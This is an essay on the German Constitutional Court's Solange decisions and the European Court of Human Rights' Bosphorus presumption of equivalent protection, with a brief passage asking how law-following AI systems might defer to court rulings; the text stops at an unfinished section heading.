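# Solange-style conditional deference as a model for how AI systems treat court rulings

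## Three European courts and the question of when to defer

Conditional deference means accepting another body's decisions without rechecking them, as long as that body meets a stated condition. The best-known legal example is named after the German word *solange*, "as long as". In 1974 the German Federal Constitutional Court declared that it would review European law as long as the European Community, the forerunner of today's European Union, lacked adequate protection of fundamental rights. In 1986 the court found that this protection had become adequate and stopped reviewing European law for as long as the protection continued. The European Court of Human Rights adopted a similar presumption in its 2005 *Bosphorus* judgment. Lang, Kovács and Kumm (2025), in *Re-Examining Solange I*, find versions of the approach in Italian, French and Polish courts as well. The same question of when to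 defer to a court, and when to stop, now arises for AI systems that are meant to act within the law.

### Karlsruhe, Luxembourg and Strasbourg

Lawyers usually call the three courts by their cities. The Federal Constitutional Court, in Karlsruhe, guards the Basic Law, the German constitution of 1949. The Bundestag (the federal parliament) elects half of its sixteen justices and the Bundesrat (the chamber of the federal states) elects the other half, each by a two-thirds majority. No ministry supervises the court. It can take up a question only when someone applies, often a private person who lodges a constitutional complaint alleging that a public authority has violated a fundamental right. It decides only constitutional questions and does not retry civil or criminal cases as a court of appeal would. According to the court's *The Court’s Duties*, its decisions are final and bind every other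 state institution.

The Court of Justice in Luxembourg has one judge from each of the Union's 27 member states. Its task is to see that Union law means the same thing everywhere. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *About the Court of Justice*, over 60 per cent of the Court's cases are questions from national courts. It also hears actions, mostly brought by the European Commission, against member states that break Union law, and it can annul acts of the Union's institutions.

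The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg belongs to the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union and is older and larger. The court decides whether states have complied with the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that had almost fifty state parties when Voßkuhle (2010) described the system in *Multilevel Cooperation of the European Constitutional Courts*. Anyone who claims that one of those states has violated the Convention can apply to the court after exhausting the remedies at home. In Germany those remedies include the constitutional complaint, so a person who loses in Karlsruhe can then apply to Strasbourg.

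Strasbourg declares whether Germany has breached the Convention. It does not apply the Basic Law and cannot quash a German judgment, so it is not a higher court of appeal. *Cooperation of Constitutional Courts in Europe* (Huber and Paulus, 2014) explains that the Convention ranks as a federal statute in Germany, below the constitution, and that Karlsruhe uses it and the Strasbourg case law as aids to interpreting German rights. In practice the German court makes a considerable effort to avoid conflict. In 2004 Strasbourg held that Germany had given too little protection to the private life of Caroline von Hannover, a princess of Monaco whom the press photographed constantly, although Karlsruhe had found no fault with the German position. Four years later Karlsruhe approved a revised approach by the civil courts.

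Neither the court in Karlsruhe nor the court in Luxembourg hears appeals from the other. Voßkuhle, who was president of the German court when he wrote, calls the whole arrangement a *Verbund*, roughly a compound of courts that cooperate without a hierarchy. The word describes the daily practice better than the theory. Huber and Paulus, also judges in Karlsruhe when they wrote, acknowledge two substantial disagreements with Luxembourg, over whether Union law prevails over all of a national constitution and whether a national court may decide that the Union has exceeded its powers.

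### Primacy, and a beekeeper

The first disagreement concerns primacy, the rule that Union law prevails over conflicting national law. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg established the rule in 1964, in *Costa v E.N.E.L.*, and held in 1970, in *Internationale Handelsgesellschaft*, that it applies even against the fundamental rights in a national constitution. The European Parliament's *Competences of the Court of Justice of the European Union* treats both cases as landmarks. Primacy extends to secondary law (the regulations, directives and decisions that European institutions make under the treaties) as well as the treaties themselves. The practical case for primacy is that if every state could hold its own constitution against a common rule, the rule would apply in some states and not in others.

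Suppose the Union adopts a regulation that requires beekeepers to list the address of every hive in a public online register, so that vets can trace disease. A beekeeper in Bavaria, who has already lost hives to thieves, refuses, and the local authority fines her. She tells the administrative court that the register violates her privacy under the Basic Law. Because Union law has primacy, the judge cannot set the regulation aside on that ground. The judge may still doubt whether the regulation is valid by the Union's own standards, which include a Charter of Fundamental Rights, but only the Court of Justice in Luxembourg can declare a Union act invalid. *Welcome to the eLearning module on the preliminary ruling procedure*, a course from the European Institute of Public Administration, justifies this monopoly by the need to apply Union law uniformly.

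So the judge suspends the case and sends the court in Luxembourg a preliminary reference, a national court's question about the meaning or validity of European law. The judge asks whether the duty to publish the addresses is compatible with the Charter. The beekeeper, the member states and the Commission can all submit their views. An answer takes well over a year on average. It binds the court that asked, and courts elsewhere in the Union must follow it in similar cases. A court whose decisions cannot be appealed must refer such a question if the answer is unclear and the court needs it to decide the case.

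If the Court of Justice in Luxembourg upholds the register, the beekeeper loses her case, loses again on appeal, and lodges a complaint with the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe. That court then has before it a German decision that rests entirely on a European rule, which the Court of Justice has already tested against fundamental rights. If it tests the rule again under the Basic Law and finds a violation, the register will operate in the other 26 member states but not in Germany. If it declines to test the rule, a German authority will have fined a German resident and the German constitution will have had no bearing on the case. If she then goes to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, the judges there will face a similar problem, because Germany will reply that it only did what Union law required.

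German measures escape review under the Basic Law only to the extent that Union law leaves Germany no choice. If the Union had chosen a directive, which sets an aim and leaves the means to the states, and had left open whether the register should be public, Karlsruhe could have reviewed the German legislature's choice in the ordinary way. Karlsruhe also now has an option beyond the two in the story. Where Union law does determine the outcome, the court applies the Union's Charter itself, within limits that Arnold and Cerny set out in *The Application of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the EU*.

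### What the Basic Law opens and what it closes

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, was deliberately designed to let in law made elsewhere. Its 1949 preamble commits Germany to serve world peace "as an equal partner in a united Europe", and Article 24 allows the federation to transfer sovereign powers to international organisations by statute. German membership of the European Communities rested on that one sentence in Article 24 for decades. In December 1992, with the Maastricht Treaty that founded the Union, the legislature added a new Article 23 for the Union alone. It obliges Germany to take part in European integration and to help build a Union committed to democracy, the rule of law, social and federal principles and subsidiarity (leaving to the states what they can do well enough themselves), with a protection of basic rights "essentially comparable" to that of the Basic Law. Voßkuhle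 points out that the legislature took its cue here from the court's own decisions. The judges' condition thus became part of the constitution, although it binds only German institutions and not the Union.

"Transfer" is a slightly misleading word. The German Constitutional Court held in 1974 that Germany opens its legal order so that outside rules can take effect there, rather than giving up portions of its sovereignty. Much of the dispute over primacy follows from this view. For the German court, Union law applies in Germany because a German statute approving the treaties requires it, and no statute can require what the constitution forbids. The European Court of Justice regards Union law as an independent legal system whose force in a member state cannot depend on that state's constitution. Each position is consistent with its own premises, and no court has authority over both to choose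 between those premises.

Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, known to German lawyers as the eternity clause, forbids any amendment that affects the principles of Articles 1 and 20, including human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. It also protects the division of the country into federal states and their part in legislation. Two-thirds majorities in both chambers can change the rest of the constitution, but even a unanimous parliament cannot change this core. Wendel, in *Constitutional Core Areas and European Law*, traces the clause to the wish to prevent the return of a totalitarian regime, and contrasts it with French practice, where an amendment can remove a constitutional obstacle to a European treaty. In Germany, only a new constitution could remove an obstacle that comes from the protected core.

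Article 23 applies the same limit to European integration, so parliament cannot permit the Union to do what parliament could never do itself. The court calls the protected core Germany's constitutional identity. The core's extent is much less certain than its permanence. Wendel objects to what he calls a "fog of identity". He argues that the court has named broad fields such as criminal law, public spending and schooling as sensitive without saying where a violation would begin, and that German politicians have avoided European projects that would probably have passed.

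### The parts of a conditional deference

Conditional deference has five parts, and a hospital that sends blood samples to an outside laboratory illustrates the first three. The first is the body deferred to, which here is the laboratory. The second is the scope of the deference, since the hospital must decide which of the laboratory's results it covers. The third is the condition, which concerns the laboratory rather than any single result. The hospital might require, for example, that the laboratory hold a current accreditation. Courts in the *Solange* tradition require equivalent protection, meaning protection of rights comparable to their own in substance and procedure, though not identical.

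The third part is the monitor, who checks whether the condition still holds. The hospital can inspect the laboratory itself, rely on an outside inspector, or wait for doctors to complain. The German Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe decides for itself whether the condition holds, but it acts only on application, so it relies on complainants and lower courts to bring the evidence.

Deference also requires choosing what rebuts the presumption. Under a general test, the presumption is rebutted only if the other body's protection has failed as a whole. Under a case test, a failure in the case at hand is enough, even if the system is sound. A single absurd blood count would satisfy only the case test.

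The last element is the fallback, which is what the deferring body does once the presumption is rebutted. It may go back to checking everything, turn to a third body, or suspend the matter. It may also raise the problem with the other body first. Huber and Paulus write that Karlsruhe must do this through a preliminary reference, giving Luxembourg the chance to correct a European body's excess of power before Karlsruhe rules on it. An arrangement needs a monitor for its condition to have any effect in practice, and a fallback to guide the deferring body when trust has broken down.

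Unconditional deference, which Luxembourg's doctrine of primacy requires of national judges, needs none of this apparatus. It takes little work and is predictable and uniform, but it continues unchanged even if the body deferred to deteriorates. Checking every decision afresh catches errors that deference would let through, but it reduces the other court's ruling to advice, doubles the work, and replaces one common answer with as many answers as there are checkers. Three of the eight justices who decided the 1974 case dissented because they feared that review by national courts would sacrifice part of Europe's legal unity and endanger the Community.

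While its condition holds, conditional deference produces the same results as unconditional deference, and the beekeeper loses under both. The difference is that the deferring court keeps the power to stop deferring, which can affect how the other court behaves. Lang and colleagues call this a "carrot and stick" method because the Karlsruhe court relaxes its scrutiny as European institutions take rights more seriously, whereas constitutional identity is a fixed limit that offers no such reward. Scholars disagree about whether this pressure improved European rights protection. Many credit it, but Ulrich Everling, a former German judge at the Luxembourg court, called the story a myth.

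Courts can also abuse a reserved power to stop deferring. In Hungary and Poland, captured constitutional courts, which had lost their independence but kept their names and powers, cited the German case law to excuse their governments from obligations under Union law. Lang and colleagues report that two scholars, Daniel Kelemen and Laurent Pech, want to return to the plain primacy of *Costa* for this reason. The objection has force, but it applies more to who holds the power to stop deferring than to whether anyone should hold it, since unconditional deference to a captured court would be no safer.

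An AI system whose makers want it to respect constitutional limits runs into the same difficulty, because constitutions are written in very general terms. From the sentence "Human dignity shall be inviolable" alone, a system cannot determine whether it may help an official compile a register of names. If the system always accepts courts' interpretations, it will follow a captured court as readily as an independent one, so whoever takes over the court also gains the system's cooperation. If it relies on its own reading instead, the constitution's meaning depends on how a company trained the system and how skilfully a user argues with it, and every copy may make the same mistake at once, with no appeal. Proposals for law-following AI have to balance these two dangers. One option is for the system to defer to courts by default unless there is evidence of a specified kind against doing so.

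## How the German Constitutional Court made its deference conditional

The German Constitutional Court worked out the terms of its deference in three decisions, in 1974, 1986 and 2000. In each case, a trader objected to a European rule on farm produce. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg had upheld the rule before the German court ruled, and the trader lost. In 1974 the German court was willing to examine such rules whenever a German judge referred one to it, but by 2000 it was turning away almost every request.

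### A deposit on maize meal

In August 1967 the Frankfurt grain trader Internationale Handelsgesellschaft obtained a licence to export 20,000 tonnes of maize meal by the end of the year. Under European rules it had to pay a deposit, which it would lose if it exported less than the licence stated. The Community was keeping grain prices above the world level to support farmers, and officials needed to know how much grain was being traded to set those prices well. The deposit gave traders a reason to do what they had announced. That October the German finance ministry reimposed a levy that made further exports unprofitable. The company stopped at about 11,487 tonnes, and the German grain agency kept DM 17,026.47 of its deposit.

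The company sued in the Frankfurt Administrative Court. *Solange I in the Mirror of Time and the Divergent Paths* (Lang, 2025) describes the judges there as staunch critics of the deposit system who had constantly refused to apply it. They first asked the Court of Justice whether the rules were valid. In December 1970 that court upheld them, in the same *Internationale Handelsgesellschaft* judgment that extended the primacy of Community law to cover national constitutional rights. It held that the grain market needed the deposit and that the system was simple and effective. It also held that losing the money was no penalty, because the company had taken on the obligation voluntarily. A trader who fell short could recover the deposit only in cases of force majeure, meaning an unusual event outside the trader's control. Lang finds this reasoning thin, because nobody could export without a licence,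 so asking for one was hardly voluntary, and because the Court of Justice never set out how the rules burdened the company.

The Frankfurt judges did not accept the answer. In November 1971 they suspended the case again and asked the Constitutional Court whether the same rules were compatible with the Basic Law. The federal government urged the Constitutional Court to reject the question as inadmissible, but it also argued in its submission that German fundamental rights limited the transfer of powers "insofar as – and so long as" the Community had no comparable rights. Lang cannot tell whether the justices took their "so long as" formula from this passage, because their personal files on the case stay closed for sixty years.

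The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 29 May 1974* (1974) held, by five votes to three, that the question was admissible. The majority reasoned that the Basic Law is open to outside law but does not let European rules change the constitution's basic structure, which includes its catalogue of fundamental rights. Whether European rules threatened that catalogue depended on how far the Community had developed, and the majority found two things missing. The Community had no directly elected parliament that could legislate and hold the other law-making institutions to account. It also lacked, "in particular", a written catalogue of rights as reliable as the German one. The majority acknowledged that the Court of Justice had so far been favourable to rights, but held that case law alone could not provide the necessary certainty for the future. As long as the Community had no catalogue that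 a parliament had adopted and that was congruent with the Basic Law's, German judges could and must refer their doubts to the Constitutional Court.

All eight justices then agreed that the deposit rules violated nobody's rights. The rules governed how a company carried on its trade but left it free to enter that trade. The Community also had compelling reasons for them, since it could not plan a market without reliable figures. The court thus claimed a power to refuse European rules in a case where it had no reason to use it. Lang doubts that rights were ever in much danger here, since the Court of Justice, its Advocate General (an adviser who proposes a solution to the judges), the Commission and the German justice ministry all thought the deposit indispensable. The court could therefore announce its principle without stopping any European rule from working in Germany or giving the other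 member states anything concrete to protest against.

### How the majority limited the power to refuse

Under the 1974 order, a German judge who doubts a European rule must first ask the Court of Justice about it, as the Frankfurt judges had done. The answer may remove the problem, because the Court of Justice may declare the rule invalid or explain that it is milder than it looked. The majority accepted that this duty also bound the Constitutional Court, although Mayer (2025), in *A Parallel Legal Universe*, notes that the Constitutional Court took another forty years to send the Court of Justice its first question.

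A judge who remains unconvinced by the answer still may not set the rule aside, because only the Federal Constitutional Court can do that. The Court took this reservation from domestic law, where it alone may strike down a statute, so that no ordinary judge can ignore what parliament has enacted. The majority reasoned that European rules deserve the same protection and that the reservation was also in the Community's interest. The Frankfurt court's behaviour supports this point. If every German court could have acted on its own reading of the Basic Law, the deposit system would have applied in some German cities and not in others. Under the reservation, a refusal requires a lower court that is convinced of a violation and a majority of the Constitutional Court that agrees.

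Even the Constitutional Court cannot declare a European rule void. It can only find the rule inapplicable in Germany, so that German authorities and courts may not act on it. The justices looked at how Germany applies the rule, because an official who enforces a European regulation exercises German public power, and the Basic Law binds all such power. The regulation itself stays in force, so a grain trader in Rotterdam who exports too little still loses the deposit. According to Lang, many courts in Europe and beyond have since adopted this approach when they review the law of international organisations.

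The majority kept the claim narrow in other ways. It reviewed only secondary European law, not the treaties, and tested that law only against the constitution's fundamental rights. It also described the problem as part of a transitional phase that would end as the Community developed.

### The case for deferring already in 1974

Justices Hans Georg Rupp, Martin Hirsch and Rudi Wand would have refused to hear the question. They accepted that Germany could transfer powers only to a Community that protected the core of fundamental rights, but they argued that the Community already did so. Since the 1950s, the Court of Justice had tested whether European measures were proportionate. In *Nold*, decided fifteen days before the German order, it had declared that it could not uphold measures incompatible with the rights that the member states' constitutions protect. France had just ratified the European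 Convention on Human Rights, so every member state was now a party to it, and the dissenters expected the Court of Justice to draw on it. Anyone affected by a European rule could also challenge the German decision that applied it, and a German court of last instance then had to refer any serious doubt about the rule to the Court of Justice.

The dissenters thought it was enough for the Community to give rights equivalent protection in substance, by whatever means. They wrote that no member state could demand that the Community guarantee rights in the same form as that state's constitution, and they rejected the idea that only a written catalogue gives legal certainty. They found the argument about the missing parliament weaker still. An elected parliament may well take more care over rights, but people still need courts to protect them against what it enacts. Germany, for example, has had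 both an elected parliament and a constitutional court to check it.

The dissenters also feared for the unity of European law, because national constitutions protect rights to different degrees, and they objected that Germany would be claiming a special status for itself. They pointed out that the Italian Constitutional Court had held only months earlier that European regulations could not be reviewed under the Italian constitution. *Solange I Between Constitutional Mimesis and Originality* (Avbelj, 2025) counts the same Italian judgment as a forerunner of the majority's approach, because the Italian judges also insisted on fundamental rights. The dissenters had a procedural objection too. The Frankfurt judges had referred the case under an article of the Basic Law that uses the word "law", which until then had meant German law, and the dissenters denied that a court may enlarge its own jurisdiction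 by analogy, however urgent the need.

The dissenters objected most sharply to the word "inapplicable". In their view, a court that declares a law generally inapplicable because it conflicts with higher law has declared it void, so the majority was using another word for a power it had disclaimed a few pages earlier. Lang replies that an inapplicable regulation remains in force in every other member state, and that the German court claims nothing about its validity there. The dissenters are right as far as an exporter in Frankfurt is concerned, because a rule that no German official may enforce might as well not exist. Lang's reply is correct for the Community as a whole, but it concedes the dissenters' point about fragmentation, since a rule that holds everywhere except in Germany is exactly what they feared. The distinction keeps the German court from deciding for other countries, but it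 leaves Community law no longer uniform.

As Lang reads the two opinions, both accept constitutional limits on handing over powers, but the dissenters would apply them only to the transfer itself, while the majority would also apply them to the rules that the Community makes afterwards. The majority's better argument is that nobody can foresee, when a treaty is signed, what regulations will follow from it. Blocking a whole treaty is also a far more drastic step for a court than refusing a single regulation. In the hospital analogy, the dissenters had examined the laboratory's accreditation as it stood in 1974 and found it in order, which was probably a fair judgment, but they left no way for the hospital to look again later.

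### Twelve years of pressure

According to Avbelj, academics sympathetic to European law condemned the order almost unanimously. Lang mentions a letter in which the German justice minister told the court's president that the court had called Germany's membership of the Community into question. The Commission considered legal action against Germany. Mayer found in government files that the Commission's president closed the matter in November 1975 with a letter saying he expected the danger would never materialise.

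Some scholars still regard the decision as parochial. Lang quotes Vlad Perju, who calls it a "frontal attack" on the doctrine of primacy. Lang also summarises a wider charge that the German court subjected a continent's law to one constitution in order to protect its own role. He replies that a court bent on keeping its powers would not have offered to give them up. The majority wanted fundamental rights protected against the Community, and was willing to let the Court of Justice protect them. Avbelj agrees, and calls the decision constructive criticism rather than a defence of national sovereignty. He contrasts it with the campaign for the American Bill of Rights, whose supporters, he says, used the language of rights mainly to weaken the new federal government and preserve slavery.

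These defences support the method of the 1974 order better than they support its condition. The majority asked for a catalogue of rights that matched the German one and for a parliament to which the other law-making institutions were fully accountable. Lang himself calls the demand for a catalogue excessive and unrealistic. Mayer goes further on the parliament, arguing that the majority either misunderstood how the Community makes law or deliberately asked for the impossible, since the Council and the Commission are not fully accountable to the European Parliament even today. A promise to defer would have no effect if its condition could never be met, so it mattered a great deal how literally the court would later take its own words.

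The Community meanwhile developed its protection of rights, and scholars disagree about how much the German court contributed to this. Sceptics point out that the Court of Justice had recognised fundamental rights as general principles of Community law in *Stauder* in 1969, repeated this in 1970, and decided *Nold* before the German order came out. Giacomo Delledonne and Federico Fabbrini therefore call the usual story a "founding myth". Everling, a former judge at the Court of Justice, added from experience that his colleagues answered to all the member states and did not respond to threats from one court. William Phelan replies that the pressure began well before 1974. The Italian and German constitutional courts had left the question of rights open in 1965 and 1967, and two leading members of the Court of Justice, Robert Lecourt and Pierre Pescatore, wrote that the Court needed to protect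 rights itself because national courts might otherwise step in.

Lang agrees with Phelan and adds evidence of his own, of varying strength. In a 2003 interview, Pescatore recalled that Lecourt had asked him to win over Walter Seuffert, who was presiding over the pending German case, and that he had failed. *Nold* then based fundamental rights on the European Convention on Human Rights for the first time, which looks like an attempt to supply the missing catalogue. The timing is suggestive, but Pescatore was recalling events from almost thirty years earlier, and nobody knows exactly what the two men discussed. The 1979 *Hauer* judgment is stronger evidence. The German court that referred the case had announced that it would take the matter to the Constitutional Court afterwards, and the Court of Justice responded by examining rights much more closely than it ever had before.

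The clearest evidence concerns politicians. In April 1977 the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission jointly declared that they would respect fundamental rights. Lang reports that the historian Bill Davies traced the declaration, which looked like the Parliament's initiative, to a conversation between the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, and Gerhard Reischl, a German Advocate General at the Court of Justice, about how to satisfy the judges in Karlsruhe. So the dates refute only the crudest version of the story, in which the Court of Justice discovered fundamental rights because of the 1974 order. The Court of Justice may still have kept its earlier general promise more carefully once others were watching. The declaration's origin also shows a risk of publishing a condition. The other side may produce something designed to meet it, such as a declaration, which is much easier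 to make than a change in how judges decide cases.

### What the court accepted in 1986

In July 1979 the Constitutional Court hinted at a change by expressly leaving open whether its principles of 1974 still applied without reservation. The case that led it to answer began in July 1976, when a German company applied to import 1,000 tonnes of preserved mushrooms from Taiwan. The authorities refused because the Commission had restricted such imports to protect European growers. The company argued that mushrooms had become scarce and that growers no longer needed protection. It received its licence when the restrictions ended in January 1977, but continued its lawsuit because it feared further refusals. The Federal Administrative Court, the highest German court for such disputes, asked the Court of Justice about the restrictions, which found nothing wrong with them. The company then complained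 to the Constitutional Court that the restrictions violated its freedom to carry on its trade.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 22 October 1986* (1986) rejected the complaint unanimously. Its part on the importer's freedom to trade sets out general requirements for any international organisation whose acts are to be exempt from German review. People must have access to independent courts with sufficient jurisdiction, including the power to review and decide questions of both fact and law. Those courts must give the parties a fair procedure, including the right to be heard, proper means of attack and defence, and lawyers of their own choosing. They must also be able, where necessary, to impose adequate and effective sanctions for violating a fundamental right. These requirements concern how a court works, and a person could check most of them without reading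 its judgments.

The justices did read the judgments, however, beginning with decisions from 1959 and 1960 in which the Court of Justice had refused to consider German constitutional rights at all. They followed its change of course through *Stauder* and *Internationale Handelsgesellschaft* to *Nold*, which they called the most important step from the German point of view. They then listed rights that the Court of Justice had since applied, including property, the freedom to pursue a trade, assembly, equality, religion and family life. They also listed principles such as proportionality, the ban on retroactive laws, the duty to give reasons and the right to an effective remedy. Besides this case law, they cited the joint declaration of 1977 and a 1978 declaration on democracy by the heads of state and government. Their last piece of evidence was the European Convention on Human Rights. All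 the member states had joined it, though the Community had not, and the Court of Justice used it to determine the content of rights.

None of this was the catalogue that the court had asked for in 1974, but the justices handled the difference by interpretation. They reasoned that the national parliaments had all approved the Convention and the European Parliament had adopted the joint declaration, which together amounted to a sufficient parliamentary commitment to a written catalogue. The court also said that its 1974 reference to an elected parliament, to which the other institutions were fully accountable, had been part of a description of the Community and never a requirement for ending German review. This generous reading of the earlier order removed the condition that Mayer suspects nobody could have met, and it let the court change its position without admitting a mistake.

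The court also lowered the standard. In 1974 the majority had demanded a catalogue of rights congruent with the whole German one. In 1986 the court asked for protection essentially equivalent to the part of German protection that the Basic Law treats as inalienable, above all the essence of each right. It conceded that the case law might still have gaps, because judges can only rule on the questions that reach them, but held that the general attitude of the Court of Justice mattered more. This brought the justices close to the 1974 dissenters' view that substance matters rather than form. Mayer observes that *Nold*, the core of the justices' evidence, was already known in Karlsruhe in May 1974. By 1986 there was also a record showing that the Court of Justice had followed through on *Nold*. The court looked for signs that the new standard was fragile or temporary and found none.

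On this basis, the German court reversed the 1974 formula. As long as the Community, and in particular the Court of Justice, generally guaranteed such protection, the German court would no longer review secondary law against the fundamental rights of the Basic Law, and would treat referrals asking for such a review as inadmissible. It therefore did not decide whether the restrictions on mushrooms had violated the importer's rights. It considered only whether the Court of Justice was unwilling or unable to protect those rights, so that protection "generally and obviously" fell short, and found no sign of this.

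This test is general, so it did not help the importer, which claimed that the Court of Justice had denied it a proper hearing. The German court replied that even if this was true, one denied hearing would not show that the Court of Justice generally refused to hear people, and only a general refusal could call the binding force of its rulings into question. The order requires a court to give fair hearings, but this requirement applies to the court's practice as a whole, so a litigant who was denied one had no remedy in Karlsruhe.

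The order did strengthen individuals' position in one respect. The Basic Law guarantees everyone access to their lawful judge, the judge whom the law assigns to the case. The Federal Constitutional Court held that the Court of Justice is such a judge for questions of European law. If a German court arbitrarily refuses to refer a question that it must send to the Court of Justice, it violates the litigant's constitutional rights, and the litigant can complain to the Federal Constitutional Court. This let the Federal Constitutional Court enforce the duty to refer even though it had stopped checking the Court of Justice's answers.

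### Bananas and the burden of proof

The 1986 order left unclear what would restart the review, and a 1993 judgment on the Maastricht Treaty led some readers to think it had already restarted. There the Constitutional Court stressed that it guaranteed the essential content of fundamental rights against the Community "in co-operation with" the Court of Justice. The Frankfurt Administrative Court, which had referred the maize case in 1971 and another European dispute in 1977, took this as an invitation to make another referral.

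Their new case was about bananas. Until 1993 Germany could import a large quantity from anywhere free of duty (1.371 million tonnes in 1992). A new European regulation then gave preference to bananas from the Community's own territories and from certain African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. These bananas could not compete on price or quality. The regulation set an annual quota for other imported bananas, initially two million tonnes for the whole Community, and charged 100 ecus a tonne within the quota and 850 beyond it (the ecu preceded the euro). It also reserved 30 per cent of the quota for companies that had been selling the favoured bananas. A group of 19 German companies had been importing about 410,000 tonnes a year from outside the favoured countries, and it received a much smaller share of the quota than it wanted. The Court of Justice upheld the regulation in 1995. In October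 1996 the Frankfurt judges asked the Constitutional Court whether applying the regulation in Germany violated, among other things, the companies' property rights. They particularly criticised the lack of any transitional arrangement for existing businesses.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 7 June 2000* (2000), again unanimous, found the referral inadmissible. The Frankfurt judges had misread the Maastricht judgment, which quoted the 1986 conditions and kept them in force. The German court would resume its review only if the Court of Justice departed from the 1986 standard. Anyone who wants a review must therefore show in detail that European law, including the rulings of the Court of Justice, has since fallen below that standard and no longer generally ensures the protection that the Basic Law unconditionally requires. To be heard at all, the challenger must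 supply a comparison of German and European protection like the one the justices carried out themselves in 1986.

The referral was also badly timed. One month after the Frankfurt judges sent it, the Court of Justice held in another importer's case, *T. Port*, that the Commission had to take whatever transitional measures it judged necessary to relieve the difficulties of the changeover. The Constitutional Court pointed this out to the Frankfurt judges, but their presiding judge, writing alone, gave an inadequate reply. The first ruling had looked like a failure to protect property, but within weeks it turned out that the European system could correct the problem. If the Constitutional Court had acted on that ruling, it would have broken with the Court of Justice over a defect already being repaired.

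This burden may be impossible to meet. A company with a dispute over import licences has to assess the whole recent record of a foreign court, at its own expense, before a German judge will look at its case. If it brings too little evidence, the case ends, and the Constitutional Court does not gather the rest itself. A decline would become visible only after many people had lost cases they should have won. Mayer describes the threshold as a structural decline or systematic failure, and says any case that does not show one will be thrown out.

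Part of this objection has good answers. The evidence is mostly published judgments, and the 1986 comparison that serves as the model fills only four pages of the official reports, so a competent lawyer could produce one. A challenger may also have less to prove than it seems. In 1986 the Constitutional Court asked whether the Court of Justice was unwilling or unable to protect the particular rights that the importer had invoked, and the order of 2000 refers to the protection required "in the respective case". This suggests that a challenger could prove a general failure to protect property, for example, without addressing religion or family life, though the order does not settle the point. And a low threshold would defeat the purpose of deferring. The Frankfurt judges referred three disputes in twenty-five years because they disagreed with the Court of Justice, and if disagreement were enough,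 every litigant who lost there would try again in the Constitutional Court.

So a challenger could probably meet this burden if the Court of Justice openly stopped protecting a right. It would be much harder to meet during a slow decline, when each year looks much like the last. And it doesn't help a person whom a generally sound court has treated badly, however grave the injustice. The German judges seem to have recognized this gap. Mayer notes that in 2015 they found a way to examine individual cases again by moving from equivalent protection to identity review, which protects the unamendable core of the Basic Law and does not require proof of a general decline.

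## The European Court of Human Rights and the presumption of equivalent protection

In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg adopted a form of conditional deference. It presumes that a state respects the European Convention on Human Rights when the state does only what European Union law requires. As in Germany, the presumption depends on how well the Union protects rights in general, but in Strasbourg an applicant can also rebut it with evidence about a single case, which can help a person whom a generally sound system has treated badly.

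### A leased aircraft in Dublin

Bosphorus Hava Yolları, a Turkish charter airline founded in 1992, had leased two Boeing 737s for four years from JAT, the Yugoslav national airline. It paid $1 million per aircraft on delivery and owed another $150,000 per aircraft each month. Bosphorus employed the crews and decided where the planes flew, while JAT remained the owner. In April 1993 the UN Security Council, trying to stop the war in Bosnia, told states to impound any aircraft in which a person or company from Serbia and Montenegro held "a majority or controlling interest". The European Community repeated the order in a regulation that bound every member state directly.

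One of the aircraft landed in Dublin that May for maintenance, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Bosphorus Hava Yolları Turizm ve Ticaret Anonim Şirketi v. Ireland* (2005). Bosphorus paid $250,000 for the work, and the aircraft was waiting for clearance to take off when the Irish authorities stopped it. In June 1994 a High Court judge in Dublin ruled that the regulation did not cover the aircraft, because JAT had no interest in Bosphorus and no say in its business. The transport minister appealed and meanwhile detained the aircraft again on a different ground. The Irish Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice in Luxembourg for a preliminary ruling.

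The Court of Justice answered in July 1996 that the regulation covered any aircraft that a Yugoslav company owned, whoever operated it day to day. It accepted that Bosphorus had signed the lease in good faith. But it reasoned that sanctions always harm some people who bear no responsibility for the situation, and that the aim of ending a war and massive violations of human rights justified even substantial losses. The Supreme Court held that this answer bound it and ruled for the minister.

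By then the lease had expired. The Security Council had suspended this part of the sanctions in 1994, but not for aircraft that states had already impounded, so Bosphorus could point out that JAT was free to fly its other aircraft while the one Bosphorus had leased stayed grounded. In July 1997 Ireland returned the aircraft to JAT, whose ownership had been the reason for impounding it. Bosphorus had meanwhile applied to the European Court of Human Rights, complaining that Ireland had violated its right to property.

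### General protection and the single case

The Court started from two principles that are in tension. States may transfer powers to an international organisation, which is not itself responsible under the Convention unless it has joined. But each state is responsible for everything its own authorities do, including what a treaty obliges them to do. If membership of an organisation excused a state completely, governments could escape the Convention by acting through organisations. But Ireland might have to choose between breaking Union law and breaking the Convention if the Court gave its membership no weight.

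The court held that a state's compliance with such obligations is justified "as long as" the organisation provides equivalent protection of fundamental rights, in both the rights themselves and the mechanisms that enforce them. The court used "equivalent" to mean "comparable", because requiring identical protection could obstruct international cooperation. It can reconsider a finding of equivalence if the organisation's protection changes.

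Once the court has found equivalence, it presumes that a state complied with the Convention when the state "does no more than implement legal obligations" of membership. An applicant can rebut the presumption by showing that the protection of Convention rights was manifestly deficient in the particular case. The court thus combined a test of the general system of protection with a test of the individual case. A single denied hearing can be enough to rebut the presumption, although it could not help the mushroom importer before the German Federal Constitutional Court.

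On the general test, the court reviewed how the Luxembourg court had recognised fundamental rights since 1969 and had come to give the Convention "special significance" among its sources. It then turned to enforcement, because the effectiveness of those rights depends on it. Private persons could challenge Community acts in Luxembourg only within narrow limits. But the Community's institutions and the member states could bring cases that indirectly benefited private persons, and national courts gave individuals most of their protection, with preliminary references to keep those courts' rulings consistent with Community law. The judges concluded that Community law gave rights equivalent protection and had already done so when Ireland impounded the aircraft.

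The court dealt with the case test in one short passage. It said it had considered the nature of the interference, the purpose of the sanctions and the Luxembourg ruling, and that "there was no dysfunction of the mechanisms of control". It did not explain how it had weighed the destruction of an innocent company's business against what the impounding achieved. All seventeen judges found no violation.

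*Bosphorus* nevertheless reduced the deference Strasbourg had shown before. In *M. & Co.* (1990), the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened applications, had refused to examine a complaint against Germany because the Community offered equivalent protection. In *Bosphorus*, the court accepted jurisdiction over such complaints and considered them on their merits.

### Seven judges with reservations

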